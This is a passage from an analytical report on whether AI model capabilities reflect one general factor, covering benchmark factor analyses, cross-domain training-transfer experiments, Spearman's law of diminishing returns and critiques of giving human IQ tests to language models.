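The four economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. After the date adjustment, parallel analysis still kept only one factor. When Zhu extracted three anyway, all four loaded on the same one, but so did a test of broad knowledge and a set of hard programming tasks that Zhu had classed as non-economic.

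Zhu also checked whether several factors predict unseen scores better than one number does. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. For the economic benchmarks, a simple average of the other scores explained 77.1% of the variance and three factors explained 80.8%, a gain of 3.7 percentage points with an interval from 1.9 to 5.5. Predictions improved clearly for three of the four benchmarks.

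The two results are compatible, because a second dimension can be too small for parallel analysis to keep and still improve predictions a little. But the improvement appeared only with linear methods. With two decision-tree methods, using three factors instead of the average raised the error by 0.18 and 0.23. The linear methods are more reliable here, since they had smaller errors overall and tree methods often predict poorly from so few cases.

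The extra factors also improved predictions of the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more on average than for the economic ones. They therefore capture something about the whole battery rather than an ability specific to paid work. When predicting each economic benchmark, Zhu kept the other economic benchmarks among the predictors, so the procedure could not show whether academic tests alone would have been enough.

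### Why training experiments can separate the causes

Correlations compare finished models that differ in size, data, budget and date all at once. An experiment can change one of these and hold the rest fixed. Researchers take a single model, train a copy of it on mathematics alone, and test both versions on other subjects. Any reliable difference in coding or law must then come from the mathematics training. The competing explanations predict different results:

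| Explanation | Effect of mathematics training on other tasks |
|---|---|
| One underlying ability | Gains on nearly everything |
| Separate abilities | No gains |
| Overlapping skills | Gains where a task shares skills with mathematics |
| Mutualism | Faster learning of related skills later on |

Most recent experiments use reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that succeeded. The main alternative is imitation, in which the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, often ones generated by a stronger model.

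Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, used the two methods to train Qwen3-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on mathematics problems alone. Reinforcement learning raised its score on a coding benchmark from 29.7% to 40.6% and on GPQA Diamond from 42.6% to 57.7%. It also raised the average on four tests that need little reasoning, such as reading comprehension and following instructions, from 45.7% to 53.2%. Imitating solutions with long written reasoning raised GPQA Diamond almost as much, to 55.9%, but lowered coding to 21.9% and the average on the four simpler tests to 21.1%. The effect of mathematics training on other subjects therefore depended partly on the training method.

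A year later, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, took the same Qwen model and problems from the same collection, and added a second model, Google's Gemma-3-12B. Both models received the same reinforcement learning on mathematics. Their scores before and after, in per cent, were:

| Benchmark | Subject | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Mathematics | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
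| LiveCodeBench | Coding | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| CoQA | Reading comprehension | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

The same training on mathematics problems helped Qwen and hurt Gemma on science, planning and common sense. Part of the reason may be that Gemma learned less mathematics, so it had less to carry over. Also, this version of Qwen had only been trained to predict text, while Gemma had already been trained to answer requests. Qwen's reading comprehension score rose by 42 points, to about where Gemma had started. The mathematics problems are unlikely to have taught Qwen to understand stories. More probably, it learned to give a clear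 answer and stop.

How researchers run a test can affect scores as much as training does. Huan and colleagues measured the untrained Qwen model at 10.7% on the planning benchmark, while Cheng and colleagues measured it at 54.3%. After training, their results were similar, at 65.4% and 66.1%. Most of the 55-point gain in the earlier study would therefore disappear with the higher baseline.

Cheng and colleagues collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from Qwen before and after training, and had another AI model sort them by solution strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that the untrained model had not used on the same question. Cheng and colleagues propose that training mainly changes how often a model uses the strategies it already has. Other tasks would then improve if the strategies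 that become more common work there too, and get worse if they need one that becomes rarer. This proposal is close to Thomson's theory of overlapping skills, but adds that strengthening one skill can displace another.

### Transfer between other subjects

Training a model in one subject often lowers its accuracy in others. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, compared 18 publicly available models before and after reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 percentage points in subjects the training covered and fell by 3.19 points in others. Because these models differed in many ways, Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems from a single area. Training on mathematics improved performance in coding, and vice versa, but neither helped with law, finance or medicine. Training on those knowledge-heavy subjects also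 improved performance in mathematics and coding.

Other studies have found different results even for mathematics and coding. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), mathematics training raised the average score on logic puzzles from 9.07% to 24.08% with one dataset and to 21.13% with another, but made the models worse at coding.

Mathematics is not always the best subject to train on. In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 1,000 problems from one of six areas at a time. On a test of working out what a short program does, the models gained 14.6 points from training on questions about tables and 5.0 points from training on mathematics. Yang and colleagues suggest that the original models had already seen so much mathematics and code that more practice improved only specialised skills. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement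 Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports the opposite ranking, in which mathematics was the most useful source and improved general reasoning by 25.9 points. Its figures are statistical bounds on accuracy rather than ordinary test scores, so they are not directly comparable with those of Yang and colleagues.

Training on other subjects often raises mathematics scores. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training on algorithmic puzzles improved algebra by 29.1% and geometry by 22.3%. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model got better at mathematics after training on any of four subjects, while its logic and puzzle scores each improved mainly after training on the same kind of problem. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), training on ordinary chat requests, with a second model scoring the replies, improved mathematics and coding almost as much as training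 on mathematics did.

A plausible reason is that the models already know a great deal of mathematics, and any practice in careful answering helps them use it. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) gives this explanation for a similar pattern. Training on other subjects raised scores in mathematics, coding and science, but did little for logic, tables and program simulation. Scores also rose much less on harder mathematics and coding tests than on easy ones. If this explanation is right, some apparent transfer is only better use of existing knowledge.

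Training on agent tasks can also carry over to mathematics and science. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on household tasks in a text-based game, with no mathematics or science. Of the versions compared, the one trained with a new reinforcement learning method scored highest on both MATH500 and GPQA Diamond. Training the model to imitate successful play lowered its GPQA Diamond score by 6.91 points.

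Neither of Epoch's explanations, taken strictly, fits these results. Training on algorithmic puzzles would not improve geometry if skills were completely separate, and the same training would not raise one test score while lowering another if both tests measured a single ability. Overlapping skills fit the results better, especially if training can also weaken skills it does not use.

That conclusion applies most directly to the last stage of training. Most of the experiments took models with 14 billion parameters or fewer that had already been trained on a large part of the web, and briefly trained them further. The general factor in leaderboard data may come mostly from differences in size and in that earlier training, which these experiments hold fixed. To test the earlier stage in the same way, researchers would have to train models from scratch with a whole subject left out, which would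 cost far more.

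## Krakauer's study of whether the general factor weakens as models advance

Even if one factor dominates the scores of all models released so far, it may be weaker among the newest. Until 2024, developers improved their models in much the same way, by making them larger and training them on more text. They have since added reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and models tuned for coding or for using software tools. Krakauer looked for signs that abilities that used to rise together are becoming less correlated.

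Krakauer collected scores for 39 models, released between February 2019 and December 2025, on 14 benchmarks. Most scores come from the developers' own reports. More than half of the score matrix is empty, because many benchmarks did not exist when the early models came out and developers seldom run new models on old tests. Only 22 models had scores on all four of MMLU, GSM8K, MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). He sorted these 22 into four periods and ran a principal component analysis on each period's scores.

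| Period | Main development | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | Early growth in model size | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | Very large models | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | More competitors and more varied designs | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | Reasoning models | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

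In 2023 and early 2024, the first component explained 92% of the variance, so a single number captured almost all the differences between models. After reasoning models arrived, it explained 64%. Krakauer suggests that a new dimension has appeared, separating models that search at length for an answer from models that recall a lot.

### What four models can show

The 64% figure is based on four models, and Krakauer warns that such a small group cannot confirm a split. He could not run parallel analysis on this group because it had as many benchmarks as models. When he ran the analysis on seven other groupings of the data, it kept one component each time.

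Four columns of random numbers for four models would, on average, give a first component that explains roughly 60% of the variance. A correlation of 0.43 among four models is compatible with a true value from −0.90 to 0.98. Krakauer's evidence for a second factor is an eigenvalue of 1.88, which seems too high. For the two middle periods, the eigenvalues in the same table are larger than those in his appendix by a factor of about *n*/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of models. The same correction would reduce 1.88 to 1.41. That is still above the rule-of-thumb threshold of 1, but the second eigenvalue of random data of this shape often is too.

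The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, is slightly better supported. When Krakauer added GPQA Diamond to the battery, the share fell from 92% to 77% between the same two periods, with seven models in each. He considers this a real divergence, because models released within a few months of each other differ little in how advanced they are. But the period with the higher share lasted thirteen months, compared with six for the next, and included both GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest model with a full set of scores. With only seven models in each period, the fall could also be due to chance. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for AI agents, reports that a trade-off between benchmarks seemed clear in seven models but disappeared in a larger panel.

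Krakauer's pooled results show much less change. When he added the models one at a time in order of release, the first component's share of the variance in the four-benchmark battery peaked at 95.5% in early 2024 and ended at 93.3%. Removing the time trend from the five-benchmark data lowered the first component's share from 90% to 77%, a drop close to the one in *One Capability or Many?*. Every pair of benchmarks still correlated positively.

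He also looked for trade-offs between abilities that the general factor might hide. He subtracted the first component from the five sets of scores and correlated the remainders. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. He concludes that models gain in one ability at the expense of another, but the subtraction itself produces most of this result. When five benchmarks have equal weights in the first component, as they nearly do here, each model's remainders must add up to zero, so a model above its general level on one benchmark has to be below it on others. If the remainders also have the same variance on every benchmark, their average correlation is exactly −0.25.

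The pairs of tests that remain positively correlated are more informative. MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlated at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, which suggests that hard reasoning tests form one group and tests of routine execution form another. However, the correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond was 0.92 in 2023 and early 2024 but 0.13 in mid-2024, again with seven models in each period.

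### Spearman's law of diminishing returns

A weakening general factor would have a parallel in people. In 1927 Spearman proposed that mental abilities correlate less among abler people, which psychologists call Spearman's law of diminishing returns. One explanation is that weak general processes limit a person's scores on every test, while the scores of people without that limit depend more on what they have practised.

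The largest review, *Spearman's law of diminishing returns. A meta-analysis* (Blum and Holling, 2017), supports the law. It combined 408 studies from a hundred years of research and found that both correlations and loadings on the general factor fall as ability rises. The effect is small, though. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* describes a study that divided 10,535 Irish schoolchildren by their verbal reasoning scores. The first component of seven other tests accounted for 43.6% of the variance among the low scorers and 36.2% among the high scorers. Dividing the children by spatial ability instead gave a gap of 6.7 percentage points, and dividing them by numerical ability gave a gap of 5.3.

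Single studies often miss an effect of this size. Korneev, Krichevets and colleagues (2021) report in *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection* that only a little more than half of the studies in the meta-analysis directly confirmed the law. In *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, Arden and Plomin (2007) tested British twins at ages 7, 9 and 10. The first component was larger in the less able group at every age, but most of the differences were not significant. In *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g*, Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey (2025) followed 17,979 American children and found diminishing returns in 26 of 34 estimates. They cite a calculation that a study like theirs needs at least 1,450 people to detect the effect reliably.

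Several things can also produce the pattern the law predicts. *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance* (Sorjonen and Melin, 2020) found in a simulation that illness or low motivation can do so, because either lowers all of a person's scores at once and makes scores correlate more strongly among low scorers. Korneev and colleagues simulated 17,000 people for whom the law did not hold. Removing those at one end of the range of general ability lowered the correlation between different kinds of test from about 0.57 to 0.33, although nobody's abilities had changed.

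### How the range of models drives the answer

The same thing happens with AI models. Suppose a model's score on each benchmark is the sum of two independent parts. One is a progress term, which reflects how advanced the model is and is the same on every benchmark. The other is specific to the benchmark and has a variance of 1. If the progress term has a variance of 4 among models from many years, two benchmarks share 4 of their 5 units of variance and correlate at 0.8. Models from a single season are about equally advanced, so the progress term might have a variance of only 0.25, which gives a correlation of 0.25/1.25, or 0.2.

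In a battery of four such benchmarks, the first component would account for 85% of the variance across the years and 40% within the season. That is a bigger fall than Krakauer's, and it happens without any change in how specialised the models are. Ceiling effects make the problem worse, because by 2025 the best models scored above 90% on several of Krakauer's benchmarks. The remaining differences between them were small, and luck or faulty questions could account for much of them.

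In real data, models' general capability is strongly correlated with their release date. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI prices, estimated this capability for 757 models and found a rank correlation of 0.88.

This affects how to interpret a widely used result from Epoch AI, which sorted 15 benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and calculated the rank correlations between them. The median correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different categories. Epoch takes the small gap as support for its Capabilities Index, but warns that benchmarks spanning many years will have higher correlations. One of the benchmarks, METR's Time Horizons, measures how long a task models can complete, and covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Another, Fiction.liveBench, covers only models released since December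 2024, and the rankings of those models might well differ from one benchmark to another.

Suppose, based on Epoch's two medians, that progress accounts for 0.68 of each benchmark's variance, a skill common to the category for 0.11, and benchmark-specific factors for the remaining 0.21. If the progress term shrinks by a factor of 16, as in the example above, the correlation falls to 0.42 within categories and 0.12 between them. The categories would then look quite distinct, even though the skills behind them had not changed. This is the extreme case because it assumes that everything the categories share comes from progress.

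Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing change over time in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, because they ran 53 models themselves under the same conditions. Reasoning benchmarks correlated with knowledge benchmarks about as strongly as with one another. They also predicted models' answers to individual questions, first from one ability score per model and then from a separate score for each benchmark. For a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, separate scores improved the predictions by only 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The method can detect separate traits where they exist, since the gain was 0.062 for tests of refusing harmful requests paired with tests of wrongly refusing harmless ones.

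The findings held in separate analyses of the 27 models from before October 2024 and the 26 later ones. If reasoning models had split knowledge from reasoning, the split should have appeared in the later group. But that group covers a wide range of ability within a narrow range of dates, from small open models with 4 billion parameters to Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a split among the leading models alone could remain hidden.

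### The period before reasoning models

For models released before mid-2024, the progress term probably reflected training compute, the amount of calculation used in training. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analysed 77 models trained only to predict text. The first component of their benchmark scores accounted for nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. Within each family of models, such as the different sizes of Llama 2, each tenfold increase in compute raised the first component by about the same amount. The same amount of compute produced more ability in some families than in others.

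Ruan and colleagues used these regularities to predict GPT-4's results on agent tasks from those of weaker models. A scaling law, which predicts performance from compute, usually requires a researcher to train many models of different sizes, but they fitted theirs to existing models. Their sample dates from when Krakauer's first component was at its peak, and it ranges from small models to large ones. Reasoning models also use a lot of compute while answering, which helps more on some tasks than on others. This is a plausible reason for abilities to become less correlated after 2024, but it can't be tested with the 2024 data.

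### Different models solve different questions

Models with similar total scores can succeed on different questions. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 21 models ten times on each question from 16 benchmarks, more than half of which test coding. They then calculated the effect of always choosing the model most likely to get a given question right. Average accuracy would rise from 82.4%, for the best single model on each benchmark, to 88.8%, and errors would fall by an average of 54%. On a test of medical calculations, accuracy would rise from 70.5% to 86.4%.

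These are upper limits, because choosing perfectly requires knowing in advance which model will succeed. Fowler and colleagues did correct for one source of exaggeration, the chance that the model with the best record on a question over ten attempts was just lucky. Most of them work at Martian, which builds software that directs questions to different models, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

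Their finding is compatible with a strong general factor. Two models that each miss a different tenth of the questions have the same total score, but together they can answer every question. Such differences would suggest separate abilities if they varied by subject, with one model better at medicine and another at code. Fowler and colleagues simulated models with strengths in different subjects, but did not establish whether the differences between real models vary by subject or have grown over time.

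### Data that would decide the question

A fall in correlations alone does not show whether models are specialising or the sample covers a narrower range of models, but the shared and specific variances can. In the example of the two benchmarks, a narrower range of models reduces the shared variance from 4 to 0.25 and leaves the specific variance at 1. If models were specialising instead, the shared variance could stay at 4 while the specific variance grew, and the specific variance would have to reach 16 to lower the correlation to 0.2.

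To compare these variances across periods, researchers would need to give models from each period the same questions under the same conditions, with questions hard enough for the best models. To separate specialisation from luck, they would need the models' answers to individual questions. They would also need several benchmarks for each ability, all in a similar format, because Desai and colleagues found that AI-graded benchmarks resemble one another more than benchmarks on the same topic do.

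Existing collections fall short of this. Even with 757 models, *The Price of Intelligence* could not determine whether capability has one dimension or several, because different benchmarks cover different models. Desai and colleagues have released their question-level results and want other researchers to build a larger shared collection. Their testing took only about 1,050 hours of computing on a high-end chip, plus the use of commercial models, so cost is not the main obstacle.

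Finding enough models is a harder problem. To detect reliably that the correlation between two benchmarks has fallen from 0.8 to 0.6, researchers would need about 100 unrelated models in each period. Only a few companies train leading models from scratch, and they don't release that many in a single season. Averaging over many pairs of benchmarks would somewhat reduce the number needed. Researchers could make up the rest with smaller models, but that would bring back the wide range of ability that makes the correlations hard to interpret.

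## Human IQ tests given to AI systems

An IQ test compares each test-taker with a large sample of people, so unlike factor analysis, it can score a single model. Programs have answered questions from such tests since the 1960s, and the early programs showed that a good score can be very weak evidence of general intelligence.

### Two early programs

*A Heuristic Program to Solve Geometric-Analogy Problems* (Evans, 1964) described ANALOGY, a program that answered questions of the form "figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of these five figures?" Most of the questions came from an American test for college freshmen. Evans described each figure by hand as a list of dots, lines and arcs. The program divided the figures into parts and worked out how they were arranged, for example that a rectangle lay inside a triangle with a dot above both. It then looked for rules that would turn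 A into B, such as removing the dot and moving the rectangle to the left of the triangle. It loosened each rule just enough that it also turned C into one of the answers, and chose the answer whose rule had lost the least detail.

Evans never gave ANALOGY a complete test, but he estimated that it could solve 15 to 20 of the 30 questions. The median score for students preparing for college was 17 in ninth grade and 20 in twelfth grade. ANALOGY could do only this task, which colleges used to measure intelligence, and by Evans's estimate it roughly matched these students.

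In *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, Sanghi and Dowe (2003) describe a program of about 960 lines of code that took whole IQ tests. It recognised types of question by keywords such as "number" and "sequence". For a number series it tried a few standard rules, such as adding or multiplying by a constant, and for word-completion questions it searched a word list. It could not handle pictures or several other types of question, so they gave it a random guesser's average score on those, such as a quarter of a point when there were four options. They also reformatted most of the questions before entering them. On twelve IQ tests the program averaged 96, close to the human average of 100, with scores from 59 to 112.5. It did best on tests with a lot of mathematics and logic and worst on tests of language and general knowledge.

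*IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) describes the program as an undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester. The paper cites it in reply to Detterman, who had doubted that anyone would soon take up his challenge to give computers IQ tests. In people, performance on number series is closely tied to the general factor, so a few of them give a fair idea of how someone will do on many other tasks. The program's success with number series did not indicate how it would do on other tasks. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo conclude that factor loadings measured in people do not carry over to machines. Reading distorted letters is the opposite case, because people do it without thinking and computers of the time could not do it. A test that kept only the questions machines fail would measure whether the test-taker is human rather than how intelligent it is.

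*Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2017) reviewed about thirty programs that took intelligence tests, very few of which could handle more than one kind of test. A language model, by contrast, answers many kinds of question without special programming for each, so its score may well mean more than the 2003 program's. But the score alone can't show this, because either kind of system could score 108.

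### How an IQ score works

Early psychologists divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100. A twelve-year-old who performed like an average ten-year-old therefore had an IQ of 83. Modern tests instead rank the test-taker against a norm sample, a large group of people of similar age who took the same test under the same conditions. The publisher converts this rank into a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15:

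IQ = 100 + 15*z*

Here *z* is the number of standard deviations above the mean on a normal curve. Someone who does better than 84% of the norm sample has a *z* of 1 and an IQ of 115. An IQ of 130 means doing better than about 98%, and only about one person in 740 reaches 145. A norm sample of 2,000 people would include about three such people, so scores that high are based on very little data.

An IQ of 130 means that a model got as many questions right as a person who outperforms 98% of their age group. A person's IQ also predicts other things. For example, if two tests scored on the IQ scale correlate at 0.5, people who score 130 on one will average 115 on the other. A model's IQ would support the same prediction only if the test measured the same ability in models as in people, and if that ability were as closely tied to the model's other abilities as it is to a person's.

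### The Wechsler scales

Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024), in *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, gave ten models parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, which psychologists normally administer in person. They turned the questions into prompts, and two clinical psychologists scored the answers using the norms for people aged 25 to 29. They left out the tests of processing speed, so they could not calculate a full IQ. Only six of the models could take the picture tests. Some of the results were:

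| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Nano | 89 | 95 | Not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 |

GPT-4o scored in the top 0.1% of people at repeating strings of digits and in the bottom 0.1% at spotting what was missing from a picture. Only about 0.2% of people have a gap between verbal and perceptual scores as large as GPT-4o's. A simple average of its three scores is 116, which would suggest a fairly bright person but doesn't reflect how uneven its abilities were.

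Some of the high scores reflect the format. In digit recall tasks, people hear the digits once and have to remember them, while the model has them in its prompt and can copy them. The Wechsler vocabulary test gives two points for a full definition and one for a vague one. In Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test*, a psychologist found that an early ChatGPT gave longer, more detailed answers than the manual required. The format also caused a few failures, such as when models told to listen replied that they could not hear.

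Galatzer-Levy and colleagues argue that the positive manifold fails in these models once perceptual reasoning is included. They cite the models' low perceptual scores, but a weakness that all the models share doesn't affect correlations. Across the six models, verbal and perceptual scores correlate at 0.49, which is about the usual value for two human tests. Working memory and perceptual scores correlate at −0.08, but most of the working memory scores are near the top of the scale and most of the perceptual scores are near the bottom. Six models are too few to settle the question.

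The perceptual weakness has since shrunk. Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, wrote harder tests on the Wechsler pattern, including strings of up to 1,600 digits. One type of puzzle, about balancing shapes on scales, came in both words and pictures. Google's models improved as follows, in per cent correct:

| Test | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
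|---|---|---|---|
| Balance puzzles in words | 46 | 90 | 97 |
| Balance puzzles in pictures | 31 | 69 | 97 |
| Completing visual patterns | 29 | 62 | 80 |
| Spotting what is missing from a picture | 53 | 63 | 80 |
| Reversing a string of digits | 39 | 89 | 100 |

The 2026 paper attributes the gap between word and picture scores to a bias in the models' architecture. Its results don't support this well, because the gap on the balance puzzles was about 20 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and had disappeared by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Scores on the other picture tests still lag, but they have improved a lot too. These percentages can't be converted into IQs because the new tests have no human norms.

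### Mensa puzzles at Tracking AI

Maxim Lott's website Tracking AI regularly gives models an online test from Mensa Norway, a high-IQ society. People have 25 minutes to solve 35 visual puzzles. Each puzzle is a grid of nine boxes with one left empty, and the test-taker chooses which of six shapes belongs there. A random guesser would get about six right. If a model refuses to answer, Tracking AI repeats the prompt up to ten times, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*.

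Early models could not read the picture puzzles in IQ tests. In *AIs ranked by IQ* (2024), Lott wrote that GPT-4 was "unscoreable" until he described the puzzles in words, after which it scored an IQ of 85. Later that year, OpenAI's o1 answered 25 of the 35 questions correctly, which The Deep Dive's *OpenAI's Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* equates with beating nine people in ten. In April 2026, Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* reported scores of 145 for both GPT-5.4 Pro and Grok-4.20 Expert Mode, and 141 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. AIgazine gives the older GPT-5.2 Pro a higher score, 147.

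The differences between the top models' scores are too small to mean much, because only one or two questions separate them. A model with 25 correct answers does better than nine people in ten, which corresponds to an IQ of about 119. It can gain at most ten more correct answers, so each one between 119 and 147 is worth about three IQ points. Mensa International says that its own version of the test is "for entertainment purposes only".

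The Mensa puzzles are also on the public web, so their solutions could end up in training data. Lott therefore wrote a second set of questions and kept it offline. GPT-4o scored 95 on the Mensa test and 64 on the offline one, according to CryptoSlate, while AIgazine reports that Grok-4 Expert Mode scored 136 on the Mensa test and 126 offline. Memorised answers could explain these gaps, but so could harder questions in the offline set. To find out whether the offline questions are harder, Lott would need the same group of people to take both tests. The offline scores do show that recent models can solve puzzles of this kind that were not in their training data.

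### NeuroCognition

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* introduces NeuroCognition, a benchmark that adapts Raven's matrices and two other tests from psychology. In the Spatial Working Memory test, the test-taker must find tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes already ruled out. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the test-taker uses feedback to work out a hidden rule for matching cards, such as by colour or shape. The rule changes without warning after five correct matches in a row.

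Ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, took the tests in text and picture versions, and did worse with pictures than with text. Eleven people took the box and card tests, and nine took a text version of Raven's matrices. On the text matrices, with eight answers to choose from, people got 43% right, GPT-5 got 54%, and Grok 4 Fast got 69%. People in an earlier study averaged 81% on the picture version.

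On the box test, people scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see their earlier moves. The models always saw their earlier moves, so the test did not measure their memory. Even so, on one version GPT-5 scored only 0.63 from pictures alone and 0.99 when it also had the same information in text. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on the easy picture version, but its results varied widely over three identical runs. The models were strongest at card sorting, where people averaged 0.78 without a record of their moves and 0.84 with one.

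Raven's matrices were much harder for people as text than as pictures, so norms from the picture version cannot be used to convert a model's text answers into an IQ. When a person describes the pictures in words, as Evans and Lott did, that person can also solve part of the puzzle for the model by choosing which features to mention.

### Whether the tests measure the same thing in models

These are all questions of measurement invariance, the condition that a test measures the same thing in two populations. In a simple factor model, a test-taker's expected score is *a* + *bθ*, where *θ* is ability, *b* is how strongly the score depends on ability, and *a* is the expected score at average ability (*θ* = 0). Scores are comparable only if *a* and *b* are the same in both populations. For example, if the expected score on a digit-memory test is 10 + 2*θ* for people but 16 + 2*θ* for models, because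 models can look back at the digits, then a score of 16 indicates exceptional ability in a person (*θ* = 3) but average ability in a model (*θ* = 0).

Researchers could test for invariance directly by giving the same questions to many people and many models. Evidence suggests that invariance often fails. Ilić and Gignac found that the groupings of tests seen in people did not fit language models. In the 2026 vocabulary test by Galatzer-Levy and colleagues, rare words were about as easy for the models as common ones. For eight of the ten models in the NeuroCognition study, the test versions that were hard for people were not generally the ones that were hard for the models, and sometimes the order was closer to the reverse. The exceptions were GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, whose patterns of difficulty correlated with the human pattern at 0.72 and 0.79, about as well as people's patterns correlated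 with one another. Invariance may therefore hold more closely for the strongest models, although a similar order of difficulty does not establish it.

Norms for machines would not solve this problem, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo doubt that anyone could produce them. People of the same age form a fairly stable population. The set of existing models changes with every release and contains many near-copies, so an "average machine" would depend on which models the tester included.

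### The dispute over altered alphabets

A dispute about analogies shows how a small change to a test can affect people and models differently. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu, 2023) found that GPT-3 matched or outperformed college students on most of a set of analogy problems. Some of these used strings of letters. For example, if "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", then "i j k l" should become "i j k m".

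Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell suspected that the models relied on familiarity with the ordinary alphabet. In a 2024 paper, *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, they rewrote the problems with a reordered alphabet, which they supplied with each problem. For example, if *e* and *m* trade places, "a b c d" becomes "a b c m" and "i j k l" becomes "i j k e". People still did well on these versions, but the scores of three GPT models fell sharply.

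Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from Counterfactual Tasks Supports Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) that the altered problems also require counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which language models are bad at for other reasons. When GPT-4 could write and run code to do the counting, it solved the altered problems about as well as people did.

The reply makes a good case that GPT-4 could find the analogy once it knew each letter's position in the altered alphabet. But the people in Lewis and Mitchell's study didn't need that help, so the original scores overstated how well the models would do on slightly different problems. The models tested are now old, and current ones may handle altered alphabets easily. Changing only the symbols is still a useful check on any IQ-style test, because if the score falls, it depended partly on familiarity with the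 original symbols.

### What an IQ score predicts about a model

The NeuroCognition study offers some direct evidence on whether such tests predict other abilities. In its factor analysis of 156 models, all ten benchmarks had loadings above 0.76 on a single general factor. The study approximated this factor by averaging scores on those ten benchmarks and one more. Across the ten models tested on NeuroCognition, this average correlated at 0.86 with the overall NeuroCognition score. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.50 to 0.97.

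Scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices, the part most like the Mensa test, had a correlation of only 0.09 with the same average, though the true correlation could be as high as about 0.7. The same scores had a correlation of 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, another set of visual puzzles, but only six models had scores on both. A high Mensa score may therefore mostly predict success at other visual puzzles.

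A model's results on a varied set of IQ-style tests probably indicate roughly where it ranks among other models, but ordinary benchmarks already show this. Reporting the results as an IQ adds a comparison with people that the evidence doesn't support, since a person with an IQ of 145 is very unlikely to have weaknesses like those of the 2024 models. The scores are most useful for comparing successive models on the same unpublished questions, where the number of correct answers works as well as an IQ.

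## "A Definition of AGI": scoring AI on ten human abilities

A single average describes a model poorly when its abilities are as uneven as GPT-4o's were on the Wechsler scales. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes ten separate scores, reported individually and as a total. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is at least equal to a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". Versatility is the breadth of a system's skills, and proficiency is their depth. A total of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

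Dan Hendrycks works at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation. His co-authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory of human abilities on which the score is based.

### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy

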